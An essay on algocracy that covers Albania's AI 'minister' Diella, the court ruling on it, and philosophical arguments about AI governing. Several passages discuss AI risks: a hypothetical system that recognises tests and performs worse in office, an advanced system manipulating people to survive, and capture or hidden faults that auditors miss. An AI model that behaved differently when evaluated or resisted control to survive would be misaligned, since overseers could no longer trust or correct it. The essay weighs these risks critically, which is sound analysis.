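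Once the system is ready, the government could get better evidence by introducing it in some institutions a year before others, then comparing the prices the two groups pay and the faults auditors later find. It could also run the system on old tenders, including some that prosecutors believe were rigged, to see which ones it flags.

### The agency and the actor

Prosecutors could supply many suspect tenders for such a test, and some of the most serious are from AKSHI itself. In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime had the agency's director and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of steering contracts to a criminal group in return for bribes. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises the work of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network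 of investigative journalists, prosecutors accuse senior officials of taking kickbacks. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. In August 2026 police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the group.

Gerond Meçe is a technology entrepreneur whose company had filed complaints against more than a dozen of AKSHI's tenders. According to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, men in a car with a police siren seized him in August 2025, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect the same group of organising the attack.

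These are allegations, and no court had convicted any of the accused when the journalists published their findings. The contract for developing Diella is not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anybody has misused the platform. Rama argued for Diella by saying that a machine can't be bribed or frightened, but that only helps if the people who run it can't be either. Someone at the agency who could change the data in a firm's virtual file could help that firm win a tender. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, told the journalists that the main question was who controls the data and who guarantees that it is sound.

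Bisha's complaint is also about a use that went beyond what she had agreed to. She had let the state use her face and voice for the assistant on e-Albania. In February 2026 she confirmed that she was suing the cabinet, AKSHI, a state-owned company and Rama himself, because nobody had asked her to be the face of a minister. She wants the court to suspend the virtual minister until its final ruling. A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit meaningless but said the government welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. According to the Austrian outlet Kosmo, Bisha says her contract expired at the end of 2025.

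### The Constitutional Court's decision

The opposition Democratic Party challenged the decrees in Albania's Constitutional Court. Its 39 deputies argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that aren't in the constitution or any law. They also argued that a program can't meet the constitution's requirements for ministers or be accountable to citizens. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority, and on 9 November it published its reasons. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) and Radio Nacional (2026) give detailed accounts.

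The judges considered three legal grounds on which they might have heard the case, and decided that none of them applied.

| Ground for a case | Why the judges rejected it |
|---|---|
| The decrees lay down a general legal rule that breaks the constitution | The provisions are addressed to one person, the prime minister, and create no new powers or institutions by themselves |
| One state body has taken another's powers | One fifth of the deputies can't bring such a case without showing that a power of their own is at stake, and these deputies had not |
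| An officeholder does not qualify for the office | The decrees did not make Diella a member of the cabinet or give it any constitutional office |

The court therefore never decided whether the arrangement is constitutional, and Diella keeps its title. The government had introduced Diella to parliament as a minister a year earlier, but the majority described it as a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently and serves as an instrument for processing data in procurement. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to it.

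The judges also set out general principles for AI in government. Public powers come from the constitution and the law, and belong to the bodies or officials the law gives them to. "The use of a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace this power," they wrote. Where AI affects people's rights, the state needs a clear legal framework, human oversight, protection against bias, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. Whoever holds the legal power stays responsible for what they do with the system's help, and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

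Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the main question and struck the provisions down. They argued that a minister must be a natural person, because somebody has to bear political and legal responsibility for the minister's decisions. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister was not just a political choice or a matter of image, because it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised.

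The majority and the dissenters largely agree about what Diella can't do, but they disagree about whether a government may call something a minister when it could not legally be one. The majority's approach makes sense if only legal effects matter, because a title without powers takes no power from anyone. The dissenters have a point that citizens need to know whom to blame. If a firm unfairly loses a contract and hears that "the minister" decided, it may take a while to learn that Rama, or an official he has never named, is responsible.

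Another judge agreed with the result but objected to how the majority reached it. He thought the first ground was enough to decide the request, and that the court had gone on to analyse claims the deputies never made. He warned that this could make it harder for people to bring those claims later, because a court may refuse to hear a matter it has already decided.

According to the court, nobody gave any power to a machine. Rama holds any power involved, a majority in parliament can remove him, and voters can remove that majority at the next election. Albania is therefore a poor example of algocracy, but the same questions will arise if the procurement system starts choosing who wins contracts.

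### Opaque decisions

The Irish philosopher John Danaher, who popularised the word "algocracy", set out the main objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), modelling it on Estlund's discussion of rule by the wise. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in the process and understand it. Algorithms often get good results by methods that people can't follow, so the more a government relies on them, the less its citizens can take part or understand, and its decisions lose legitimacy even if they improve. Danaher doubts that there is a good solution. Refusing to use the algorithms means giving up their results, and he is not confident that we can make them clear enough, or ourselves clever enough, to follow them.

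A hypothetical tender shows the harm opacity does. Suppose a city wants a firm to run its school kitchens. Price counts for 60% of the score and quality for 40%, and the lowest bid gets 100 marks for price. Firm A bids €900,000 and firm B bids €1 million.

| | Price mark | Quality mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 70 | 88 |
| Firm B | 90 | 80 | 86 |
| Firm B with a higher quality mark | 90 | 86 | 88.4 |

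Firm A can check the price marks with a calculator. It can also complain that price should count for more, which is a dispute about ends for the city council to settle. But if the system gives firm B 86 for quality instead of 80, firm A loses the contract and the city pays €100,000 more. If a human panel had given the mark, firm A could ask the members what they saw in B's kitchens. If the system produces only a number, firm A has no reasons to dispute.

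In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), Volkov disputes part of Danaher's argument. He accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads the government to break its obligations to the public or violate their rights. A minister who hides her reasons may be breaking a duty to explain herself. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that the standards we use for human rulers don't apply to it with quite the same force. He thinks critics of algocracy need a different argument, but he doesn't conclude that algocracy is legitimate.

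This reply seems strongest against an AI that rules with no official responsible for it. The Albanian court's principles would close the gap in ordinary cases, because they always leave the duty with a person or an institution. If the law requires a city to give firm A reasons, the city breaks that duty by using a system that cannot supply them, whether or not software can have duties.

Volkov is also right that automated decisions can go wrong for reasons other than opacity. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing while on benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight and to have hidden that income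 while on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. The scheme raised unlawful debts of about A$1.7 billion against more than 400,000 people. Anyone could have understood the calculation, but individuals had to disprove the debts, and officials carried on for years despite warnings that the scheme was unlawful.

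### The power to contest

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection centres on contestation. *Slaves to the algorithms?* (Sparrow 2026) starts from republicanism, a theory of freedom unrelated to the American party. On this theory, a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over her, even if they use it kindly, as a gentle slave master might. Governments avoid holding such power partly by letting citizens challenge what they do.

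Sparrow gives four reasons to worry about algocracy. If nobody can find out the reasons for a decision, citizens can't contest it, which puts its legitimacy in doubt. If they also can't contest the government's choice to use AI, its decisions become arbitrary and therefore threaten freedom. People who leave too much to AI may lose the habits they need to defend their freedom. Finally, AI may make a government so powerful that it no longer has to fear revolution.

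The last two worries depend on predictions, and the evidence from Albania has little bearing on them. The first two fit the case well, although not quite as Sparrow describes it. Meçe's company understood AKSHI's tenders well enough to file complaints against more than a dozen of them. If the prosecutors are right, somebody made complaining too dangerous. A system that published its marks and reasons could be a real improvement, because many people could see the same evidence and kidnapping one of them would not hide it. Sparrow's argument therefore counts against an opaque system run by the prime minister's own agency, and perhaps in favour of a transparent one run by somebody else.

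The deputies' case raises Sparrow's second worry more directly. They challenged the decision to have a virtual minister at all, and the court ruled that they lacked standing on the grounds it considered. They can still argue against Diella in parliament and voters can remove Rama, so his power is not arbitrary in Sparrow's sense, but an election every four years is a crude way to challenge a procurement system.

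### Who is the author?

Suppose the system is working and recommends firm B for the school kitchens, and an official signs the contract. Under the court's principles, the decision is hers and she must answer for it, but she might still have had no real part in the choice.

Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI. In 1943, English judges held that officials may use a minister's powers in his name, because no minister could personally make so many decisions, and that he must answer to parliament for what they decide. Few people think this makes the decisions any less the government's. The minister can question his officials, overrule them and replace them, and they can tell him that his policy is a mistake.

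The official who signs the system's awards may have little control over them. If she has 20 awards to sign each day and needs three or four hours to check one properly, she can check only two. If the system gets one award in 20 wrong, it makes about one mistake a day, and she will catch about one every ten working days. She is legally responsible for the nine she misses. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because the person nearest the machine takes the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

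It is fairer to say that Diella wrote none of these awards, and that their author, if they have one, is whoever set the system up. A city council would be the arrangement's author if it chose how much price and quality should count, published the weights, had a sample of the results audited and could switch the system off. Lovett and Zuehl say the same of community members who leave decisions to their elders. This is probably enough for school kitchens, since hardly anyone thinks that citizens have to author the choice between two caterers. Firms and taxpayers need an honest choice and a way to challenge a bad one.

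Laws are different, because they set goals as well as the means of reaching them, and everyone must obey them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the first law written entirely by AI was passed in Brazil in 2023. It was a Porto Alegre city ordinance that protected residents from having to pay for stolen water meters. A councillor had asked ChatGPT to draft it, and told his colleagues only after they had passed it unanimously. Perhaps he should have told them sooner, but the council could read every word, amend it or vote it down, so the ordinance was as much theirs as one drafted by a lobbyist or a clerk. It would be harder to say the same of a 900-page bill that nobody had time to read, whoever wrote it.

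Schneier and Sanders think we will be governed with AI, rather than by it, for some time yet. They worry about who controls it. A legislator can use AI to turn her own principles into the text of a bill and depend less on lobbyists. But if party leaders control the software that every office uses, members could end up handing them their power. Rama's procurement reform moves power toward the leadership even without AI. He has said that ministers no longer have any role in tenders, because a central purchasing body now runs them, and the digital files on the bidders would be in a system run by an agency under his authority.

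The United Arab Emirates has announced plans to go further than Albania in using AI for lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and update laws, which officials expected to make legislation up to 70% faster. Two months later the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. An adviser has no vote, so on paper this role is more modest than the one Rama promised Diella. Given Albania's experience, the announced starting date is not proof that ministers rely on the system.

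The plans would also take less control over lawmaking away from the public than they would in a democracy. Hereditary rulers govern the seven emirates. A limited group of voters elects half of the federal council, which can only advise on laws. An AI that drafted those laws would do the work of civil servants and legal consultants, so Emirati citizens would have about as little share in writing their laws as before.

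## The argument for handing government to a better AI

Diella has never had the power its title implies, so we can't judge from its record whether a machine should govern. Philosophers have considered an imaginary machine that governs very well. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, calls his version the algocrat. It would use everything people have digitized, from Confucius to medical databases and building plans, to judge what is just and what is good for the whole society. It would know what citizens want, from their votes or from data about their lives, but would not have to do what they want. It would decide which preferences deserve any weight and how to settle conflicts between them.

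The algocrat would therefore choose ends as well as means. Futarchy leaves the ends to elected representatives, and DeepMind's system learned from earlier players' votes how to share out money. The algocrat would decide for itself how many jobs a tax cut for the poor is worth, and its answer would become law even if most voters disagreed.

Instrumentalists value democracy because democracies tend to respect rights, settle conflicts peacefully, grow richer, limit inequality and give people much of what they want. If the algocrat did better on all of these, instrumentalists would have reason to replace democracy with it. They could object that AI systems are biased, that people can hack or manipulate them, and that an advanced system might manipulate people to survive. Lechterman accepts these objections to systems with such faults, but argues that if engineers could remove the faults, a consistent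 instrumentalist would have to regard the transfer of power as "a moral obligation". He does not recommend the transfer himself, and concludes that democracy may need better arguments than philosophers have given for it.

### Mountaineers and lifeguards

Arneson's *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019) defends the instrumentalist principle behind Lechterman's conclusion. Arneson's earlier essay *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2009) opens with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, "things belong to people who are good for them", and Arneson thinks the same of political power. The philosopher Steven Wall defends a similar view and denies that treating people as equals requires giving them equal political power.

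Arneson asks us to imagine five strangers stuck on a mountain, who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers and two are beginners. The beginners want an equal say in choosing the route, since the choice affects everyone equally. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers, because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes it worse and puts other people in danger. He thinks this is still true if a bad route would lead only to broken bones or a freezing night, and also if the descent lasts for the rest of their lives.

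In another of Arneson's examples, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach. The sunbathers have a duty to help, but only the few with lifeguard training can organise a rescue that saves everyone. The others therefore have a duty to obey the lifeguards. Arneson applies the same reasoning to government. Living without a government is a disaster, especially for vulnerable people, so everyone has a duty to support one that works. If only an undemocratic government could work, people would have a duty to support it, though he calls that condition a "big if".

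These examples support rule by the algocrat without committing the expert/boss fallacy. Arneson denies that competence gives anyone a right to rule. Experts might make better laws and still leave a country worse off, because voting can make people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. In that case, the experts should not rule. For Arneson, the algocrat's wisdom would give it no claim to power, and citizens would have to accept its rule only if their lives, or other people's, went better under it.

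Arneson himself supports democracy because he expects it to produce better results. He also thinks nobody knows how to write a neutral test of moral competence. An exam can find people who plan well and know a lot about public affairs, but they could use those abilities for bad ends. A country could instead give power to a party with a particular theory of justice, and Arneson imagines one that protects free speech, personal freedom and the interests of the poor, and abolishes only the right to choose the government. An algocrat built to follow a fixed theory of justice would closely resemble this party. Arneson admits that the Bolsheviks' version of this strategy has a horrible record, and says that a state that can survive only by unjust repression should give way to another.

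### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, defends a less ambitious proposal, in which people choose society's goals and an AI chooses the policies. His argument has three premises:

1. We should judge policies by a society's fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. Governments should adopt the best policies by that standard.
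3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain areas, such as science, engineering and complex economic questions.

Sætra does not think the third premise is true yet. To test the others, he imagines that a society finds a box of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reasons.

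Critics might say that people would not accept a government in which they take no part. Sætra replies that citizens would still decide what kind of society they want, and that more people might take part if politics were only about fundamental values. To the objection that nobody could understand the AI's decisions, he replies that politicians already rely on economists whose methods they can't follow, and that they care about the result a new tax system would have.

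Both replies are weaker than they look. Citizens who told the box to be fair to future generations would not have told it whether to discount climate damage at 2% or 3%, and that choice can reverse a policy decision. They would have to supply many such numbers themselves or let the box choose ends as well as means. A politician who doubts one economist can ask another, but nobody could give a useful second opinion on a box far better than every expert.

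Sætra accepts the box only if citizens set its goals democratically, a human council supervises it, and people can take over if it fails. He notes that many machine-learning systems worked badly during the pandemic because engineers had trained them on normal behaviour. He also thinks the origin of the box matters. If it had appeared from nowhere, no group would have reason to object to its rule, but companies build real AI systems, mostly for profit, and giving power to a system also gives some to its makers. According to the University of Oslo, he has since argued that people who care about human involvement in politics may need "new, and stronger, defences" of it.

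### Authority as a service

Even if the algocrat governed better, citizens might have no duty to obey it. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how such a duty could arise in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that authority is a service to the people subject to it. A ruler's commands should reflect reasons that already apply to those people, and the commands normally bind them if they would follow those reasons better by obeying than by judging for themselves.

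Suppose a town has a drought, and everyone ought to leave enough water for the neighbours. A resident who works out her own fair share is right on 60 days out of 100, while the daily limit that the water board announces is right on 90. If she obeys the board, she does what she already had reason to do on 30 more days. On Raz's account the board has authority over her in this matter, although she never agreed to it and may not have voted for it.

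She gets this benefit only if the limit replaces her own judgement. If she follows the board only when she agrees with it, she always does what she thinks best and is back to 60 days. Raz therefore held that a genuine command replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh.

Raz's account seems to favour the algocrat over any existing government. He thought that a government's authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject. An expert on medicines, for example, may have no duty to defer to the government's judgement about which drugs are safe. But if the algocrat judged every subject better than everyone else did, this exception would disappear, and its authority might be as general as governments claim theirs is. The main remaining exception would be matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Viehoff gives romantic choices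 as an example, and people who care about authorship would add lawmaking.

### How citizens would know

Viehoff requires that people can tell who the expert is, and he bases this requirement on a version of Raz's idea. Suppose two AI systems both claim to govern well. On questions of public policy, the sound one is right 90% of the time and the faulty one 30% of the time, while a citizen is right 60% of the time on her own. If she can't tell the systems apart and obeys one at random, she will be right 60% of the time on average, which is no better than relying on her own judgment. If she can pick the sound one 70% of the time, she will be right 72% of the time. Whether obedience helps her therefore depends on how well she can recognise the sound system as well as on how good that system is.

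We can easily judge many kinds of expert without having their skills. Viehoff points out that he can't make shoes but can tell whether they fit. He thinks moral judgement is different, because we use the same ability to decide what is fair and to check whether someone else decided fairly. Citizens who think inequality is the country's worst problem would trust a system whose past decisions had reduced it, while citizens who care most about personal freedom might trust another, so neither system would have authority over everyone.

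Viehoff allows one way around this. If somebody's quick decisions often match the view I reach after thinking for longer, I have reason to trust her when I'm short of time. The algocrat could earn trust this way if citizens kept coming to agree with decisions they had at first disliked. But the algocrat would be the most powerful influence on what they thought. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, so citizens' later agreement could come from the algocrat's good judgement or from its persuasion.

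People could also obey without knowing why they should, as small children obey their parents. Viehoff grants that this can work as long as the mark people go by, such as being a parent, accompanies good judgement. In politics, he argues, people who want power have an incentive to acquire the mark without the judgement, and subjects who don't know why they are obeying can't tell when to stop. A software update, for instance, could change how the algocrat decides without changing its name or official seal. If the system in the example is sound for 20 years and faulty for the next 20, citizens who obey it throughout would do no better than if they had always judged for themselves.

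If the algocrat's authority came from a statute instead of its expertise, citizens could benefit even if they couldn't judge it, as long as the people who appointed it could. But Viehoff warns that people who write rules for the distant future should worry that the qualities they select for will stop mattering. This is less of a concern for voters filling an office for four years. A country that heeded this warning would appoint an AI for short terms and test it again each time.

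### Could reasonable people reject it?

Estlund would object to the algocrat's argument even if it were sound. His earlier essay *Why Not Epistocracy* starts from Aristotle's argument against rule by a few wise people. Even the wisest person would usually decide better together with others, just as several good students working together would do better on an exam than the best of them alone. To justify rule by the wise few, one must therefore show that they are wiser than every larger group that includes them, not just wiser than everyone else. Aristotle accepted that someone might be so wise that consulting others would only do harm, and thought that such a person ought to rule.

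The corresponding comparison is between an AI that governs alone and a parliament that takes the AI's advice. The evidence gives some reason to doubt that the parliament would do better. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and adding people tended to worsen results when the AI was already better than they were. But most of the tasks were narrow, such as spotting fake reviews, and did not require balancing competing values.

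Estlund's acceptability requirement raises a different problem. On his view, people can accept that education improves judgement and still reasonably doubt that educated voters would govern better. Similarly, it may become unreasonable to deny that an AI system makes excellent forecasts but still be reasonable to doubt that it would govern well.

The demographic objection applies differently to a machine. The algocrat does not belong to any race, class or sex, so nobody could complain that the state had ranked his neighbour above him. But it would have learned from writing that represents some groups much better than others, and a company would have chosen how to train it. Lechterman replies that an intelligent enough algocrat would also have read the feminist and postcolonial criticism of that writing, and could allow for the bias. Perhaps it could, but people who doubt its judgement have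 no reason to trust it to assess its own bias.

Engineers can test a machine for bias more thoroughly than anyone can test an electorate. They could give the algocrat the same 10,000 welfare cases twice, changing only the claimants' names, and compare the answers. This would answer objections about any bias that somebody had thought to test for, but not Estlund's worry about biases that nobody has identified. That worry is harder to dismiss when the ruler is a new kind of mind than when it is a group of graduates.

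Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, claims that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He is probably right about objections to selecting some citizens over others, such as Ingham and Wiens's. Estlund's requirement is harder to answer, because Donahue's definition assumes that the AI decides better than humans, which a reasonable critic may doubt about an actual system. Donahue still opposes AI rule, for a reason to do with moral achievement that would apply even if nobody had such doubts.

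### What anyone has measured

Researchers have measured forecasting better than any other part of the algocrat's job. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores the probabilities that people and AI systems give to future events. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best AI model scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. The models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public. The institute projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to early 2028.

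Matching superforecasters would be a remarkable achievement, but most of the questions they answer are about what will happen. A lawmaker needs to know what would happen under each of several laws, only one of which will pass. Tests on past events have another weakness, which is that the model may have learned the answers from text written afterwards. In 2023 two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked a Google model to forecast American inflation as if it were still in each of several past quarters. Its errors were smaller than those of professional forecasters, possibly for this reason.

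Researchers have mostly tested AI on single policy tasks. In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials had. OpenAI's GDPval test compares the work of AI systems with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The company reported in December 2025 that graders had judged its best model's work at least as good as the professionals' in 71% of comparisons. The occupations in the test's government category included compliance officers and social workers but not legislators. The test leaves out much of a legislator's job, which Lechterman describes as including negotiating compromises, managing staff and meeting people with a stake in a decision.

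There is less evidence about economic decisions with real money. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into giving them discounts. A later trial with newer models mostly made a profit, but people could still talk the system into bad deals. Lobbyists would have much more to gain from manipulating an AI government than the employees had from manipulating the shop.

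Sætra cites the AI Economist as a sign of what may be possible, but its taxpayers were simulated. Nobody has published a comparison between an AI system and a legislature on real outcomes, and no country has let an AI make its laws. Such a comparison would have to show the AI doing better by every reasonable measure, including some that nobody had told it to improve. A country could begin with one subject, such as parking charges, and let an AI set policy in 50 randomly chosen towns while councils kept control in 50 others. After five years it could compare the results, but they would be very little evidence of how well an AI would handle tax or war.

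### Why an instrumentalist might refuse

Even an instrumentalist who expected good results could have reasons not to hand over power, because some errors would be hard to find. Suppose the algocrat makes 10,000 important decisions a year and a hidden fault spoils one in every 1,000. If auditors examine 100 decisions a year and recognise a bad one half the time, they have about a 5% chance of catching the fault in any year. On average it would take them 20 years, and by then the system would have made about 200 bad decisions.

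The tests used to choose the system could also mislead. Suppose nine candidate systems score 90 out of 100 both in tests and in office, while a tenth recognises when it is being tested and scores 95 in tests but 50 in office. A government that appoints the system with the highest test score will get the one that governs worst, and more tests of the same kind won't prevent this.

Another danger is capture, since whoever could change the algocrat's instructions would control the government without having to win an election. Dictators need soldiers, tax officials and judges to carry out their orders, and some of them may refuse. Arneson notes that an undemocratic state may have to make sure that its senior officers support it. If machines did these jobs, the state would have less need for loyalty tests, but it would also lose people who could refuse orders. An honest algocrat might be safer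 than human officials as long as nobody tampered with it. The instrumentalist has to judge how well a few engineers and their employers could resist very large bribes to change its instructions.

Sætra's human council would protect against both dangers only if its members checked the system's work. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources to increase employment. Clerks were supposed to review its recommendations but questioned fewer than 1% of them. The recommendations may have been good, but the clerks may also have been too busy to check them or afraid to disagree.

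The council's members would also need to know how to govern, and people lose skills they don't use. A 2025 study of Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it to find growths. The share of patients in whom they found at least one growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some of the drop. But the doctors had used the AI for only a few months. After 30 years of government by the algocrat, nobody under 50 would have drafted a budget that was put into effect.

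This would make the transfer hard to reverse even if the algocrat never resisted. A law might let citizens vote to switch it off, but they could use that right only if they noticed something was wrong and somebody could run the pensions and the power supply the next day. To keep the transfer reversible, people would have to maintain the skills and institutions that the algocrat would make unnecessary.

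### A small chance of permanent failure

An example with invented numbers shows how much revocability is worth to someone who cares only about results. Suppose parliament produces 100 units of welfare a year. The algocrat produces 110, but each year it has a 0.5% chance of failing because of a hidden fault or capture. After a failure the country gets 20 units a year. The table gives the expected total over a century.

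| Government | Expected welfare over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Parliament | 10,000 |
| Algocrat, and failure is permanent | about 9,060 |
| Algocrat, and people restore parliament five years after a failure | about 10,630 |

If failure is permanent, the algocrat is the worse choice, even though it has a 61% chance of governing for the whole century without failing. Most people who lived under it would be better off than under parliament, and would probably think its critics foolish. If people can restore parliament, the algocrat becomes the best choice, with the same chance of failing.

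With these figures, an irrevocable transfer is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of failure is below about one in 420, which would be very hard to show from experience. After 20 years without a failure, a system's yearly risk could still be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. Showing by the same standard that the risk was below one in 420 would take about 1,260 years without a failure. Sixty countries could together gain that much experience in about 21 years, but the evidence would be much weaker if they all used the same model, because one fault could affect all of them at once.

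A defender of the algocrat can reply that parliaments fail too. If parliament had a 0.3% chance each year of collapsing into a permanent dictatorship that also produced 20 units a year, its expected total would fall to about 8,900, below that of the irrevocable algocrat. So the choice depends on how the two risks compare. Democracies have often collapsed, but many have returned within a few decades, as in Germany, Spain and Chile. Their citizens remembered how to run elections, parties and courts, and the dictators grew old. After several generations of government by an AI, citizens may no longer know how to run these institutions, and the AI may not age.

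Arneson points out that a government can be more democratic in some respects and less so in others, so a country doesn't face a single choice between democracy and its alternatives. An instrumentalist could therefore give an AI power over some subjects for fixed terms, and keep a parliament and civil service able to take the work back. With the figures above, this would still do slightly better than parliament alone even if keeping them ready used up 8 of the algocrat's 10 extra units a year.

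## The arguments against being ruled by a better AI

If engineers removed the dangers of hidden faults and capture, and everyone could rely on the algocrat to govern better than any parliament, an instrumentalist would have no objection left. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), a paper about who should choose the values that AI systems follow, considers whether leaving the choice to experts might amount to "value imposition" or "domination", which would be wrong even if the results were good. Such complaints could still apply to a perfectly reliable algocrat.

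Philosophers base their objections to rule by a better AI on equality, self-determination, moral achievement or authorisation. They disagree about whether people must make every decision themselves, choose the goals, or only keep the power to dismiss the AI.

### Equality

Christiano, who thinks citizens should choose their society's aims, also argues from equality, as Viehoff explains in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014). Everyone has a strong interest in being publicly treated as an equal. Just laws can't achieve this by themselves, because people disagree about how much different interests matter, so a fair tax can look like contempt to the person paying it. If everyone has an equal vote and obeys the result, everyone can see that they are being treated as equals.

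Viehoff doubts that respect requires obedience. Respecting people's capacity for judgement might mean protecting their freedom of speech and giving them a vote. But if I campaigned against a law because I think it is a mistake, I can't be obeying it out of respect for the correctness of my opponents' judgement.

Viehoff's own argument starts from marriage. A husband may care as much about his wife's interests as his own and have the same rights as she does. But if he earns much more and could easily manage without her, he can get his way whenever they disagree, and they are not living as equals. Knowledge can have the same effect. Suppose a couple want to raise a Christian family, and the wife, a church deacon, knows far more than her husband about how to do that. They would come closer to their own ideal if she made all the important decisions, but they would lose some of their equality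 unless he decided other matters of similar importance. Viehoff thinks citizens are in a similar position. If they obey laws that nobody had a greater say in making, they avoid settling their disputes by who is richer, stronger or cleverer. On this view, ensuring that nobody has more say than anybody else is much more important than giving everybody a say.

The algocrat seems to pass this test, since no citizen has any say and so none has more than another. Viehoff himself allows that people can remain equals by submitting their disputes to an impartial arbitrator outside their relationship. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) reports that Kolodny, who also defends democracy on grounds of equality, has written favourably about inherited laws. We have no social relations with dead lawmakers, so they can't be our superiors.

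Sparks and Jayaram extend the point to machines. When a police officer may search anyone he reasonably suspects, people depend on his will even if he is decent. An automated system has no moods, and nobody needs to be polite to it. Britain's 650 MPs also have far more say over the law than a bus driver does, whereas under the algocrat no citizen would have more say than another. A common argument for democracy therefore appears to support replacing it.

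One reply is that equality among subjects is not enough, since despotism, as Rousseau wrote, makes everyone equal by making them count for nothing. But on the view that Kolodny and Viehoff share, a despot is objectionable because he is a person who stands above other people. Whether the same objection applies to the algocrat depends on what it is. Sparks and Jayaram consider systems that apply laws people have made, and they set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. The algocrat would decide what justice requires, so it is harder to regard as a tool. If it had a will, it might be a kind of benevolent king, and nobody knows how to find out whether it has one.

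Sparks and Jayaram also think that even if the algocrat had no will, citizens would lose the mutual evaluation they have with human officials. A judge evaluates the people she sentences, but they can also blame and resent her, and she may feel it. In a caste system, by contrast, those at the bottom are not supposed to blame those at the top. A prisoner can say that a machine's sentence was wrong, but it makes little sense to resent the machine, and its designers can often say truthfully that they didn't foresee his case. Sparks and Jayaram think a marriage would lack something essential if neither partner could blame the other, but since society isn't a marriage, they aren't sure how much the loss matters there.

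The equality argument is much stronger if a few people own the algocrat or can adjust it. Suppose 30 employees of a company can change the weight it gives to jobs, growth or the environment. Everyone else's taxes depend on those 30 people, even if the employees never change the settings. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank's lending algorithm. If customers did not elect the bankers, can't contest the decisions and wouldn't accept the reasons for them, the algorithm merely carries out the bankers' will. It may still be better than a banker who decides case by case, because it treats like cases alike and customers can learn what to expect.

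Under the argument from equality, elected representatives would have to install the system, citizens would have to be able to challenge its decisions, and it would have to rely only on considerations that everyone could accept. This brings back elections, at least for control of the system's settings. The alternative is to lock the system so that nobody can change it. No living person would then have more influence than any other, but nobody could correct its mistakes. Someone who cared only about equality would have no reason to object to a locked system, so the argument supports equal control over whoever can adjust the machine but does not require people to make the decisions themselves.

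### Self-determination

Viehoff distinguishes equality from collective autonomy, which people have when they shape the rules they live under. An outside arbitrator can take away people's collective autonomy while leaving them equal. He thinks this autonomy is valuable too, and that its value may explain why people would rather have a democracy than an arbitrator. The political theorist Anna Stilz develops the idea further, arguing that people have a serious interest in being able to see their institutions as their own, and that good government by outsiders leaves them alienated from the state. Her argument is based on the harm of this alienation rather than on the value of making something together, which is the basis of Lovett and Zuehl's joint authorship.

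The usual comparison for rule by a better AI is benevolent colonial rule. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935 while it was still under American control, said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. His reason was that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own.

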